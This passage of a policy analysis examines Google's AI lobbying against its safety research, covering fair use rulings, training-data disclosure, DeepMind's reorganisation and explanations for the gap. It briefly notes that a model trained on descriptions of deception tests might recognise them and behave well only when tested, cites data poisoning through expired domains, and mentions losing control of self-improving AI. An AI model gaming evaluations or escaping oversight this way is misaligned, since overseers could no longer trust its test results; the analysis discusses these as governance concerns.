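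| Disclosure of training data | No duty that reveals trade secrets | No detailed reports | Nothing beyond existing duties |

### Where the law stood in late 2026

No American appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The Third Circuit was the first to rule on any kind of AI training, on 29 September 2026, in Thomson Reuters' case against ROSS Intelligence. To train ROSS's search engine for lawyers, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The court ruled for Thomson Reuters on three of the four fair use factors, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have trained on judicial opinions, which are free. The judges wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a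 justification for copying."

They also explicitly distinguished ROSS's tool, which only found existing passages, from AI that writes new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the main question about generative AI remains open.

Two trial judges in California ruled for generative AI developers in 2025, with reservations. In a case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In a case against Meta, Judge Chhabria found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that "market dilution", large numbers of AI-written works competing with the originals, could change the result in a better-argued case. The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*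 (2026).

The White House's official position is that the courts should decide whether AI training is fair use, according to Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026). Google has a direct stake in the result because a group of independent musicians has sued it. So far, Google has argued that the musicians gave permission for training when they uploaded their videos to YouTube.

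The UK government has moved away from Google's position, at least for now. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, the government said that a copyright exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. Most of the 11,520 consultation responses opposed the exception. The government admitted that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI development, and it promised to make no changes until it was confident of the results.

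Google kept lobbying in June, when its head of public policy in Britain, Katie O'Donovan, said that companies had to go abroad to train models, which "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the British industry. Complete Music Update pointed out that this argument works only as long as some other country allows free training. Each government that gives in to it makes it more persuasive in the next country, so governments could end up competing to offer the weakest copyright law.

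The EU's AI Act already requires a developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual works. A newspaper could therefore learn that a developer had crawled its site heavily, but not which articles the developer used.

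### The rights holders' reply

Google's distinction between training and outputs leaves a gap. Suppose the newspaper's critic has reviewed every restaurant in town for 20 years. A model trained on her reviews can tell a visitor where to eat without repeating any of her sentences, so the visitor has no reason to open the newspaper. These recommendations harm the newspaper, and the model can make them only because the developer copied the reviews. But they don't infringe copyright, so the newspaper has no claim if copyright law applies only to outputs.

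Google can reply that copyright has never stopped a rival critic from reading the reviews and writing her own guide, which is also the point of the library analogy. This is a fair argument about principle, but the critic would need months to write one guide, while a model can produce thousands in an afternoon. Judge Chhabria's warning about dilution concerns this difference in scale. Google has also cited a paper from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, to support its claim that there is "no evidence" that training displaces sales. However, a British government review found too little evidence to be confident about the effects in either direction.

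Rights holders can also use some of Google's arguments against it. Google told the British government that any particular work "is not necessary" for training, because only the whole collection matters. This explains why Google doesn't want to pay each owner. But if a developer doesn't need a newspaper's archive, it has a weaker justification for copying it, and the Third Circuit counted the lack of necessity against ROSS. A court might still accept that a generative model needs the whole collection, even if it doesn't need any particular work.

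The argument about value has a similar problem. Removing one newspaper from the training data would hardly change a model, so a single newspaper has almost no bargaining power, but removing every newspaper would leave the model with much less information about the world. Newspapers could gain bargaining power by negotiating together, as songwriters do through collecting societies. Google also opposes collective licences for AI training, calling them "extremely challenging and disproportionate" because so many kinds of works and rights are involved.

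Finally, Google cites its own deals as evidence that copyright exceptions don't prevent licensing. Its News AI pilot programme pays more than 200 publications, and it has made hundreds of agreements for specialised content. But more deals make it easier for a newspaper to argue that free copying costs it a sale. The Third Circuit accepted this argument for headnotes, although the two Californian judges had rejected it for books.

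Opt-outs answer some of these complaints. Google says its Google-Extended control, which lets a website refuse to have its content used for training Gemini, doesn't affect the site's place in search results. In its British response, Google cited a study that found nearly a quarter of news publishers already blocked its AI crawler. But an opt-out doesn't remove articles from models already trained, and it doesn't cover copies that readers have pasted on other websites. Google refuses to look for those copies, saying it is not the developer's job "to police the internet". *Copyright and AI* (2025), the response of CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, called the opt-out "difficult to implement technically".

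Google has moved slightly closer to the publishers' position. *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Google said in June 2026 it was exploring new "value exchange models" with them. Google would pay some websites that help an AI model give up-to-date and accurate answers, and would still decide which ones.

### Does any of this concern one of the four risks?

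Copyright doesn't fit any of the four risk areas at the level of severe harm. A newspaper that loses its readers suffers a real loss, but one far less severe than a pandemic.

Below that level, the closest match is structural risk. If Google alone agreed to pay the newspaper, readers could still leave it for other companies' chatbots, so changing one developer's behaviour would not save it. The loss of writers' and photographers' income therefore arises in the same way as a structural risk, but is less severe. It would become more serious if local reporting disappeared in much of a country and voters no longer knew what their officials were doing. That is possible, but several other things would have to happen first, and newspapers were already losing money before anyone trained a chatbot on them.

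In its request to the US government, Google mentions the effect on rights holders only to call it insignificant. The request would not reduce the harm to them, could make it worse, and would place no duty on developers. Google's argument to the British government relates slightly to misalignment, because Google said that training on diverse data helps "guard against bias", and Shah and colleagues count a biased model as misaligned.

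Google's requests on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or face, are more clearly connected to a risk. Google supports the NO FAKES Act, an American bill against unauthorised replicas, which are an ordinary kind of misuse. In Britain, however, it argued that only people who knowingly publish a harmful replica should be liable, not the developer of the tool. This matches its wider position on customers' misuse of its models.

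### Would disclosure also help safety testers?

Rights holders want to know what data developers trained their models on so that they can enforce their rights. People who test models for dangerous abilities also want to know, for different reasons.

A tester who asks a model questions about virology needs to know whether the questions and answers were in its training data, because if they were, a high score may reflect only memorisation. A tester with access to the data could also check a developer's claim that it removed instructions for making viruses more infectious. Access could help in testing for misalignment too, since a model trained on descriptions of the standard tests for deception might recognise one, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring.

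The lists that newspapers want would not help much with this, because testers learn little from knowing that a developer crawled a particular newspaper's website. They need to search the data itself, or at least see the rules the developer used to filter it.

Google has three main objections to disclosure. The first is that the mixture of data is a trade secret, because developers work out by experiment which combination produces the best model. The second is that developers can't know who owns everything on a web that changes constantly. The third concerns security and bears directly on misuse. Google cites research on data poisoning by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could buy expired domains that a public dataset still linked to and fill them with his own material. The next developer to download the dataset would then train on that material.

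The security objection is a good reason not to publish every link, but a much weaker reason to withhold the data from a government institute that already tests unreleased models in secret. Protecting trade secrets is also a weaker reason for withholding data from the institute, since testers could sign confidentiality agreements.

In an April 2025 letter to a House of Commons committee, Google (2025) wrote that courts can already order disclosure in copyright cases, with safeguards for confidential information. That might help the newspaper if it could afford to sue and had some reason to suspect copying, but it would not help a safety tester, who has no copyright to enforce.

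In its June 2026 proposal for a frontier regulator, Google wanted auditors to work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, to protect intellectual property. Even auditors, then, might not see the training data. Google could let government testers search the data on its own computers and still protect its secrets, but it does not appear to have offered this.

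## Who decides Google's AI policy positions

Google's policy staff made the company's requests on copyright, chips and energy, while Hassabis, who works in a different part of the group, made the most ambitious proposals on misalignment. Job descriptions, signatures and staff memos show who speaks for Google and, mostly, whom each person reports to, but outsiders can only infer what happens when the policy staff and Hassabis disagree.

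### Two policy teams

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, heads Google's lobbying and also has a formal role in its internal rules on AI. According to his official profile, Google's *Kent Walker*, he oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world. According to GASA's *Kent Walker*, a conference biography, he also oversees legal, risk and compliance matters, supervised the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then became chair of the company's AI Responsibility Council.

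Walker also sits on the executive council of TechNet, a trade association, according to its page *Kent Walker*. His seat makes TechNet's letters slightly better evidence of Google's views than ordinary membership would, although he is one executive among many.

Google DeepMind has its own policy staff. Tom Lue, a lawyer who once worked at the White House budget office, is its vice-president for "Frontier AI Global Affairs". Stanford's *Tom Lue*, a biography that predates the changes of autumn 2026, lists legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance among his teams. Owen Larter leads the laboratory's policy and public affairs. According to Ditchley's *Owen Larter*, his team runs partnerships with governments and works to shape regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It is unclear whether Lue reports to Walker, whose organisation has almost the same name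 as Lue's job title.

Google DeepMind therefore works on policy as well as researching risk, and Google's lobbyists do not simply ignore risk. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2025 safety paper, is a director for frontier safety and governance, so he probably works in Lue's part of the lab. Lue's public statements are a lot like Walker's. On a podcast described in Poddtoppen's *How DeepMind Redteams AI and Why It Matters*, Lue argued for harmonised standards that protect people without stifling innovation.

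The names on Google's main statements since 2025 show a rough division of labour.

| Date | Statement | Who signed or presented it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | New AI Principles, without the pledge on weapons | Hassabis and James Manyika |
| July 2025 | Decision to sign the EU Code of Practice | Walker |
| December 2025 | Memorandum with the British government | Hassabis |
| June 2026 | Proposal for a frontier regulator (FARO) | Walker |
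| July 2026 | Proposal for a standards body | Hassabis, on his own Substack page |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Pichai |

Walker usually speaks for Google when it responds to a law or proposes one. He was also Google's witness at the Senate Intelligence Committee's September 2024 hearing on foreign interference in elections. Hassabis deals more with heads of government and ministers, as at the G7 lunch in Évian. Pichai signed for Google when the other party was the U.S. president.

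### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control from the start. When Google bought the company in 2014, they got Google to promise not to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, as TIME reported a decade later. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board.

A promise from a parent company to its subsidiary is hard to enforce, because the parent can replace anyone who complains. A separate legal structure might have given someone outside Google's management the right to refuse. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks with DeepMind's managers, who wanted such a structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

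DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023 brought the laboratory closer to Google's products. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that a vice-president of product would join his leadership team and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, would lead a new scientific board. Hassabis gained a much bigger organisation with much more influence over what Google built, but Google now depended on him for its commercial products and so was less likely to let the laboratory go its own way. By August 2026 he was describing Google DeepMind to its staff as "the AI engine room of Google", in a memo he and Pichai published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

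### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, as Nolan recounts in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Hassabis and Manyika signed the post that announced the new principles. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and Google made a similar argument to the White House five weeks later.

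Walker had supervised the principles that contained the pledge, and Hassabis put his name to the version without it. This doesn't fit the view of Hassabis as the cautious scientist and Walker as the commercial lobbyist. Hassabis may have agreed with the change, or he may have accepted a decision he could not stop. No public evidence shows which.

In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned after months of internal advocacy achieved nothing, according to Nolan. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May DeepMind employees in London began campaigning for a union, which Google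 has declined to recognise voluntarily.

Refusing the deal would have hurt Google's business. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft accepted similar terms, while Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse also does little to support the objectors' case, because it depends on the developer's intent, and a military use that Google has agreed to in a contract hardly goes against that intent.

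The dispute over the Pentagon deal ran between researchers and executives, and there is no sign that DeepMind's leaders took the researchers' side.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Observer noted that Google abolished Google DeepMind's separate post of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis advises him, works with Pichai on AGI strategy, and continues to run Isomorphic Labs.

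Pichai and Hassabis both presented the change as a way to give Hassabis more time for that strategic work. Pichai also wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Google had good reason to worry at the time, because its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still unreleased after missing several deadlines and some of its best-known researchers had left for rivals. On the same day, Google announced that Jeff Dean, the laboratory's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company, but said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

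Three anonymous DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. The Financial Times also reported that control was moving to Silicon Valley and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin's influence was growing, according to Insider.gr's *Google*, a Greek summary of its report. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

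Much of the change had happened earlier. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), Kavukcuoglu had reported to Pichai as Google's chief AI architect since June 2025, while still reporting to Hassabis as chief technology officer. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Hassabis hadn't been running the laboratory from day to day. If so, the reorganisation took away less of his power than the headlines suggested. But as a chair who only advises, Hassabis can no longer overrule Kavukcuoglu, as he could when he was chief executive.

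### Safety testers move to global affairs

A second change, three weeks later, bears more directly on policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says Google planned to move about 90 people who work on "AI responsibility" from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September. The Wall Street Journal was first to report the plan, after seeing an internal email and staff discussions.

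The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. Some members feared they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and no longer be able to ask the right questions. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

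Google replied that the move would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Two years earlier, in April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* gave nearly the opposite reason for moving responsibility teams from the research division into DeepMind, which was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The 2024 reason seems better for people who test models, because a tester who hears informally about a new training method can design a test for it the same week.

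Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased Gemini model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, in the same week that Walker's staff are telling a Senate committee that voluntary testing works well. Before the move, the finding would have gone to a manager whose main concern was the model. Now it might go to a manager whose colleagues are writing the testimony. That manager might tell those colleagues to change the testimony, so lobbyists could end up better informed about misuse than before. Or the manager might ask the tester to repeat the experiment and report after the hearing. There is no evidence of such pressure, but the new structure makes it easier to apply.

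The arrangement isn't entirely new, since Lue already oversaw both policy and safety governance within DeepMind. Observer reported in September that Shane Legg still led DeepMind's technical AGI safety teams, so the researchers who study misalignment apparently remain with the model builders. But many of the people who test for misuse now work alongside the lobbyists.

### "Priority zero"

In November 2026 Kavukcuoglu told Stephen Morris of the Financial Times that reaching AGI first was the company's constant goal. "Being at the frontier is priority zero and Google is executing," he said, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. By then Google had released four new Gemini models and was back near the top of the industry's rankings.

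Kavukcuoglu credited much of this to self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors. He said Google would keep human oversight of the process because it might otherwise lose control of a superintelligent system. He set no limit on how much of the work AI could do.

Hassabis, by contrast, had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down two months earlier, and his Dublin speech in October was largely a warning. The two men agree that losing control is a danger but differ on pace, because a company can't easily make arriving first its main goal and also support a slowdown that might let someone else do so.

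But Hassabis is also competitive. In his August memo he told staff that Google had all the ingredients to lead, "and I firmly believe we will". Kavukcuoglu said he still worked closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on leading language models.

### One company or two centres of power?

Google may be a single company that adjusts its tone for different audiences, or it may have two centres of power, its management and DeepMind's founders, one of which holds most of the power. In the first case, the same person should sound different in different places, and Google's requests to any one audience should match. In the second, DeepMind's leaders should sometimes ask a government for things that the company then leaves out of its own requests.

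Different audiences explain the contrast between Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis fairly well. Morris reported that Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day the month before the interview, because investors doubted its plans to spend $205 billion. Kavukcuoglu, newly promoted and speaking to a financial newspaper, had every reason to sound sure of winning. Hassabis's tone changed between a memo to worried staff and a speech at a summit on AI. Google DeepMind also employs people to coordinate what its leaders say. Its job advertisement *Executive Policy Engagement Manager* lists writing talking points and keeping executives' external communications "consistent" among the duties, but doesn't require those communications to be consistent with Google's lobbying.

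The plans for a regulator are harder to explain by a difference in audience. Google's June paper and Hassabis's July essay both addressed American policymakers, within about a month of each other, but only Hassabis asked for tests of deception and the power to coordinate a slowdown. He had worked on his plan for months, and both texts used the same stockbrokers' regulator as a model, so the two teams probably knew of each other's work. If they did, somebody chose to leave those elements out of the company's version. That is a fairly mild inference, but it fits unequal power better than different audiences.

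Hassabis himself signed the removal of the weapons pledge, which counts against the theory of two centres. A supporter of the theory could answer that the laboratory had already lost the argument in 2021. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both Hassabis's agreement and his opposition would then count as evidence for it.

Moving the responsibility team shows who can reorganise DeepMind. It doesn't show that DeepMind's leaders objected, and Kavukcuoglu may have welcomed the change.

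On balance, Google looks like one company whose most famous scientist, Hassabis, has had unusual freedom to go further than its official position. To be a separate decision-maker, DeepMind would need some way to block Google's decisions, and it has had none that outsiders know of since the talks on legal independence failed. The reorganisation left Hassabis free to speak and gave him more time to do so, but he no longer runs the laboratory whose models his standards body would test. Pichai, the only person above both Walker and Kavukcuoglu, could make mandatory review Google's position by asking Congress for it in the company's name, but he does not appear to have done so.

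## Explanations for the gap between the research and the lobbying

Google does not appear to have explained publicly why misalignment and structural risks, which worry its researchers, are mostly missing from its requests to governments. Outsiders have to infer the reason from what the company has written. At least five explanations are plausible, and each leads to a testable prediction.

### Five explanations

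According to the commercial explanation, Google's policy staff work on whatever could cost the company money or slow its sales, so they never take up a problem that costs it nothing. This doesn't require anyone at Google to be cynical. The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of this view, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He expected companies to seek rules that help them, so Google's proposal for a regulator doesn't refute him. If the explanation is right, Google's requests should follow cost and revenue, whatever the risk. A request for an expensive duty that gave Google no advantage over its rivals would count against it.

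The gap may reflect a division of labour, in which engineers deal with risks through the Frontier Safety Framework and technical standards, while lobbyists ask for things that only a government can provide, such as a permit for a power line. If so, there is hardly a gap, because Google may take a risk seriously without lobbying about it. A severe risk that is missing from the lobbying should then appear in the company's internal rules or in technical standards, and a risk that the engineers can't handle should appear in the lobbying.

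Google and Google DeepMind may also be separate organisations in practice, with different views. If so, we would expect DeepMind's staff to ask for more safety measures than Google's, whatever the year or audience.

Alternatively, Google may adapt its lobbying to the government in power. Some of this is sensible, because a lobbyist who used the Biden administration's vocabulary with Trump's officials would probably have wasted their time. If this explanation is right, Google's wording should change between administrations and between countries. A stronger version of the explanation is that its requests change too.

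Finally, Google's leaders may sincerely believe that somebody will build AGI soon and that the world will be safer if a careful company gets there first. Policies that secure electricity and training data would then also be safety policies, because they keep the careful company ahead. If this explanation is right, Google should make this case consistently to every government. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that AI companies' leaders are "selected for believing in the upside" and probably expect enormous personal rewards from continued development. Such people could be honest and still underestimate the danger, which is a reason not to rely on their sincerity alone.

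Three comparisons test these predictions, using the documents below.

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google's comments to the US Commerce Department | "multi-layered, multi-stakeholder approach to AI governance" |
| February 2025 | Google's response to the UK copyright consultation | "rights holders should have choice and control" |
| March 2025 | Google's submission to the White House | "disproportionate attention to the risks" |
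| April 2025 | Google's letter to a House of Commons committee | "getting the detail right will be critical" |
| June 2026 | Walker's post on the frontier regulator | "keep people safe without impacting progress" |
| July 2026 | Hassabis's essay on a standards body | "coordinating a slowdown in development" |

### Washington before and after January 2025

In June 2023, under President Biden, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred a "multi-layered, multi-stakeholder" approach, according to Newsio. It agreed that audits, assessments and certifications could help show that AI systems were trustworthy but warned that these checks were difficult to carry out, Search Engine Journal reported.

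In March 2025, Google welcomed signs that policymakers' focus on risk was "beginning to shift under the new Administration" of President Trump. It quoted Vice President Vance's call to "catch lightning in a bottle" and looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity".

Google's examples of what AI can do for the world changed too. In 2023 they included "tackling climate change", in a passage that Reason quotes. In February 2025 Google told the British government that AI was already "mitigating climate change". A few weeks later its submission to the Trump White House mentioned healthcare, science and the economy, but not the climate. Google's climate research is very unlikely to have collapsed in those weeks. This is only one phrase, but adaptation explains the omission better than the other four explanations do.

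Google's requests changed much less than its wording between the Biden and Trump administrations. It wanted regulation by sector under both presidents, and it even defended the Biden-era guidelines on national-security AI to Trump's officials. The request to override state laws on frontier models seems to be new. But California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, while Biden was still president, so the request may have been a response to California more than to the election.

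The two governments also asked different questions, which explains some of the change in tone.

Adaptation explains less well why Google proposed a frontier regulator with annual audits in June 2026. Trump was still president, so a change of administration can't account for the shift. The White House had become more interested in testing by then, so Google may still have been following the mood in Washington, but this looser explanation is harder to disprove.

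The commercial explanation fits the 2026 proposal fairly well. California already required Google to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a federal audit of that framework would have raised Google's costs only modestly. Gondwe reports that Google also wanted the regulator to balance safety and innovation with "speed to market in a global race". He worries that a regulator with this goal would find it hard to justify delaying a model.

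Google has accepted some costs, but these are weak counterexamples. Its June paper supports the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep the cost of data centres off household bills, but Google needs local approval for its data centres and so has a good commercial reason to reassure residents. Google has also endorsed 14 bipartisan bills on AI and jobs, according to PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers*, but endorsing a bill costs nothing until Congress passes it.

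The announcement of the endorsements described a federal affairs team that Google formed in 2024 and a "serious effort to proactively endorse" policies that spread the benefits of technology. If that is accurate, Google became more active on legislation before Trump returned to office.

### Washington and London in early 2025

Google's response to the British consultation and its submission to the White House were weeks apart, and both covered training data. Because the same company was addressing two governments, comparing these documents is a better test of whether Google adapts its requests to its audience than the first comparison.

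Google repeated each government's own language back to it. It used Vance's lightning metaphor with the White House. With the British government, it quoted the slogan "AI maker, not an AI taker" from the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and noted that the prime minister wanted AI at the centre of his industrial strategy. Google wrote to the Americans about "ensuring that America's lead endures" and offered the British "a competitive advantage". These promises don't strictly conflict, since Britain could pull ahead of France without catching the United States, but they are consistent with a company adapting its message to each government.

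The two documents fit the sincere-strategy explanation less well, because neither argues that AI is safer when a careful company leads. The March submission presents the American lead as a matter of prosperity and national security, and the case for British copyright reform is mostly about growth. The omission is odd, because the argument would probably have pleased the White House and done Google no harm.

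Other companies have come closer to making this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies present development as a race to manage severe risks before adversaries can exploit them. It argues that this framing encourages acceleration, and that "regulatory leniency becomes the only patriotic option".

Google also accepted a legal opt-out for rights holders in Britain, where the government had already proposed one, but didn't mention an opt-out to the US government.

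Google softened its tone further when it wrote to a parliamentary committee on 2 April. In February it had been concerned about "excessive transparency requirements". In April it wrote only that "getting the detail right will be critical", although it still preferred the same law.

Press Gazette reported that OpenAI, responding to the same British government, asked for a broad exception without an opt-out. Adaptation can't explain that difference, but Google's business might. Google sells advertising tools to news publishers, who keep between 70% and 95% of the revenue by Google's account. It also owns YouTube, which uses robots.txt to control what crawlers can take from it. A company with an enormous library of its own has much more to gain from opt-outs than one that mostly needs other people's content.

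The best support for the division-of-labour explanation comes from a later hearing in London. In January 2026 Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, misprints the year as 2025 in its heading. Baroness Lawrence asked her what would happen "if an AI decided to go rogue". Walden replied that executives oversee the risks before a launch and that Google monitors its products afterwards. She didn't suggest a law. The explanation predicts this for misalignment, which Google DeepMind's own framework covers.

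The explanation that Google's lobbyists ask for whatever its engineers can't do fits structural risks poorly. If it were right, these risks should have been near the top of the lobbyists' list in March 2025, but Google asked for worker training and little else that would help.

### Before and after Hassabis's essay

Kent Walker published his post on the frontier regulator on 25 June 2026, and Hassabis published his essay 19 days later. Both addressed the same government on the same subject, so the main difference was the author.

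Walker wrote that the debate was stuck in a "false choice between over-regulation and no regulation" and promised a middle way that would not affect progress. Hassabis, by contrast, wrote that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and was prepared to consider slowing progress.

So far this fits the theory of separate organisations. But if that theory were right, other DeepMind executives should have sounded like Hassabis afterwards, and Google executives like Walker.

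Walker kept to his position. In their podcast interview two weeks after the essay, he and Frazier were still discussing the June plan as Google's proposal. The others don't fit the pattern. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said that AI was "too important" not to regulate but that the rules had to be "right size", according to NDTV's *AI Is Too Important Not To Regulate, Says Google DeepMind's Top Voice*. When the interviewer pressed her, she didn't explain what the right size was. She referred to Hassabis's proposal but also said that an "application specific focus" was probably the right approach. That is Google's policy for everyday AI, and it is very different from testing a model before anyone has applied it.

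James Manyika, a senior Google executive, also said that AI was too important not to regulate, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*. He added that people should take existential risks seriously and that AI's abilities should not advance faster than risk management. Manyika is also a director of the DeepMind Institute, so he doesn't perfectly represent Google's side. Still, a DeepMind executive sounded like Google's lobbyists and a Google executive sounded a little like Hassabis. The difference in requests seems to come more from Hassabis personally than from his organisation.

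The commercial explanation also fits poorly with his essay, because mandatory review could keep a Gemini model off the American market. The Los Angeles Times reported that he discussed the plan with nearly every major AI laboratory and several chief executives, including Dario Amodei, before publishing the essay. So Google's management almost certainly knew about the plan and didn't stop him.

A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that an essay on a personal web page earns Google some goodwill without committing it to anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had just delayed the wide release of new models under pressure from the Trump administration, so goodwill in Washington was valuable. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until Google adopts or rejects the stronger plan.

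### What studies of companies and regulators add

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt policies and procedures because outsiders expect them to, whether or not these help with the work. If a policy conflicts with the work, the organisation can "decouple" the two by keeping the policy, letting the work continue as before and avoiding close inspection. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, a hospital's managers might all sincerely support a hand-washing rule even though nobody checks whether staff follow it.

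Some of Google's conduct fits the view that its Frontier Safety Framework is purely ceremonial. The framework's thresholds became harder for outsiders to check, and Google wants audits by the proposed regulator to stay confidential. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, which Nolan covered, Google's practice fell short of its public commitments. But if the framework were purely ceremonial, Google would have had little reason to publish a separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro or to give UK AISI early access to the model.

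Meyer and Rowan's theory also doesn't directly explain the difference between the safety paper and the White House submission. The theory is about the gap between an organization's formal statements and its everyday work, and both documents are formal statements. It would be better evidence of decoupling if Google's engineers ignored what its safety researchers recommend, but outsiders can rarely observe that.

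For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on regulatory capture. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which problems a law should address before anyone argues about its details. Gondwe makes a similar criticism of Google's June paper, saying it divides harms into a few exceptional ones that deserve a new regulator and familiar ones that existing laws can handle. Google never had to argue that misalignment was unimportant, because its definition of a frontier model already left misalignment out.

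Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety measures to resist oversight. Google's March 2025 submission recommended voluntary standards for labelling AI content and promoted its own SynthID watermark as "industry-leading". The regulator Google proposed in 2026 would begin by checking frameworks that the companies had written. On this view, safety research helps the lobbyists because it makes outside rules look less necessary. That is a little unfair as a general account, since someone has to develop a good watermark before a government can require one.

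*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites both papers. It also cites *A Bias Towards Business?*, in which Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and found that comments from businesses influenced the final versions while other comments did not. This finding helps explain why companies take such care over their submissions, though it doesn't show that Google's submission worked, because the AI Action Plan was not a federal rule.

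None of these studies can establish a motive, because a company that sincerely believed in its own caution would also try to set the agenda and offer its safety framework as a model.

### How well each explanation does

Google's own account is closest to the sincere strategy explanation. Walden told the parliamentary committee that Google's approach had to be "bold and responsible", with equal attention to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Walker wrote that his middle way "can protect the public without paralyzing progress". If safety and speed support each other, Google's research and lobbying are consistent. Sometimes they do, since a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. But they conflict when safety requires a slowdown, and Google's official requests have never included one.

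| Explanation | US, 2023 to 2026 | US and UK, early 2025 | Before and after the July 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Mostly fits; the 2026 regulator would cost Google something | Fits; free training data in both countries, and opt-outs suit YouTube | Fits Walker; Hassabis's mandatory review is awkward |
| Division of labour | Fits misalignment; fails on structural risks | Little evidence; Walden's later answer fits | Fails; Hassabis asked a government for tests of deception |
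| Separate organisations | Not tested; Google wrote all the documents | Not tested; Google wrote all the documents | Fits Hassabis and Walker; fails for Ibrahim and Manyika |
| Adaptation | Fits the wording; fits the requests only loosely | Fits the wording and the opt-out | Doesn't explain why two authors differed before the same government |
| Sincere strategy | Weak; Google justified the lead by prosperity and security | Weak; Google offered each country an advantage | Partly fits; both wanted safeguards, but only Hassabis would slow down |

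Commercial interest best explains what Google requests, and adaptation best explains how Google words it. The two are compatible, since a company can choose requests that suit its business and then word them to suit the government. Many of the people involved may also be sincere, because it is easy to believe that what helps your employer helps the world. The division of labour could still explain why nobody in the policy team thought to mention misalignment.

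Some of these explanations are incompatible. If Google and Google DeepMind want different things, the group as a whole can't be following one consistent strategy. Unlike the commercial explanation, the division-of-labour explanation predicts that lobbyists will ask for help with structural risks, because engineers can't solve them. The evidence so far favours the commercial explanation on this point.

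Commercial interest and sincere strategy are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both would lead Google to make the same request whenever the safer policy is also the more profitable one. Cases where safety costs Google money are more useful. For example, Google could ask Congress for mandatory review of its own models, or for a duty to report intrusions like Gemini's. Internal emails showing that executives considered such a request and why they dropped it would be even better evidence, but outsiders would probably see them only through a lawsuit or a leak.

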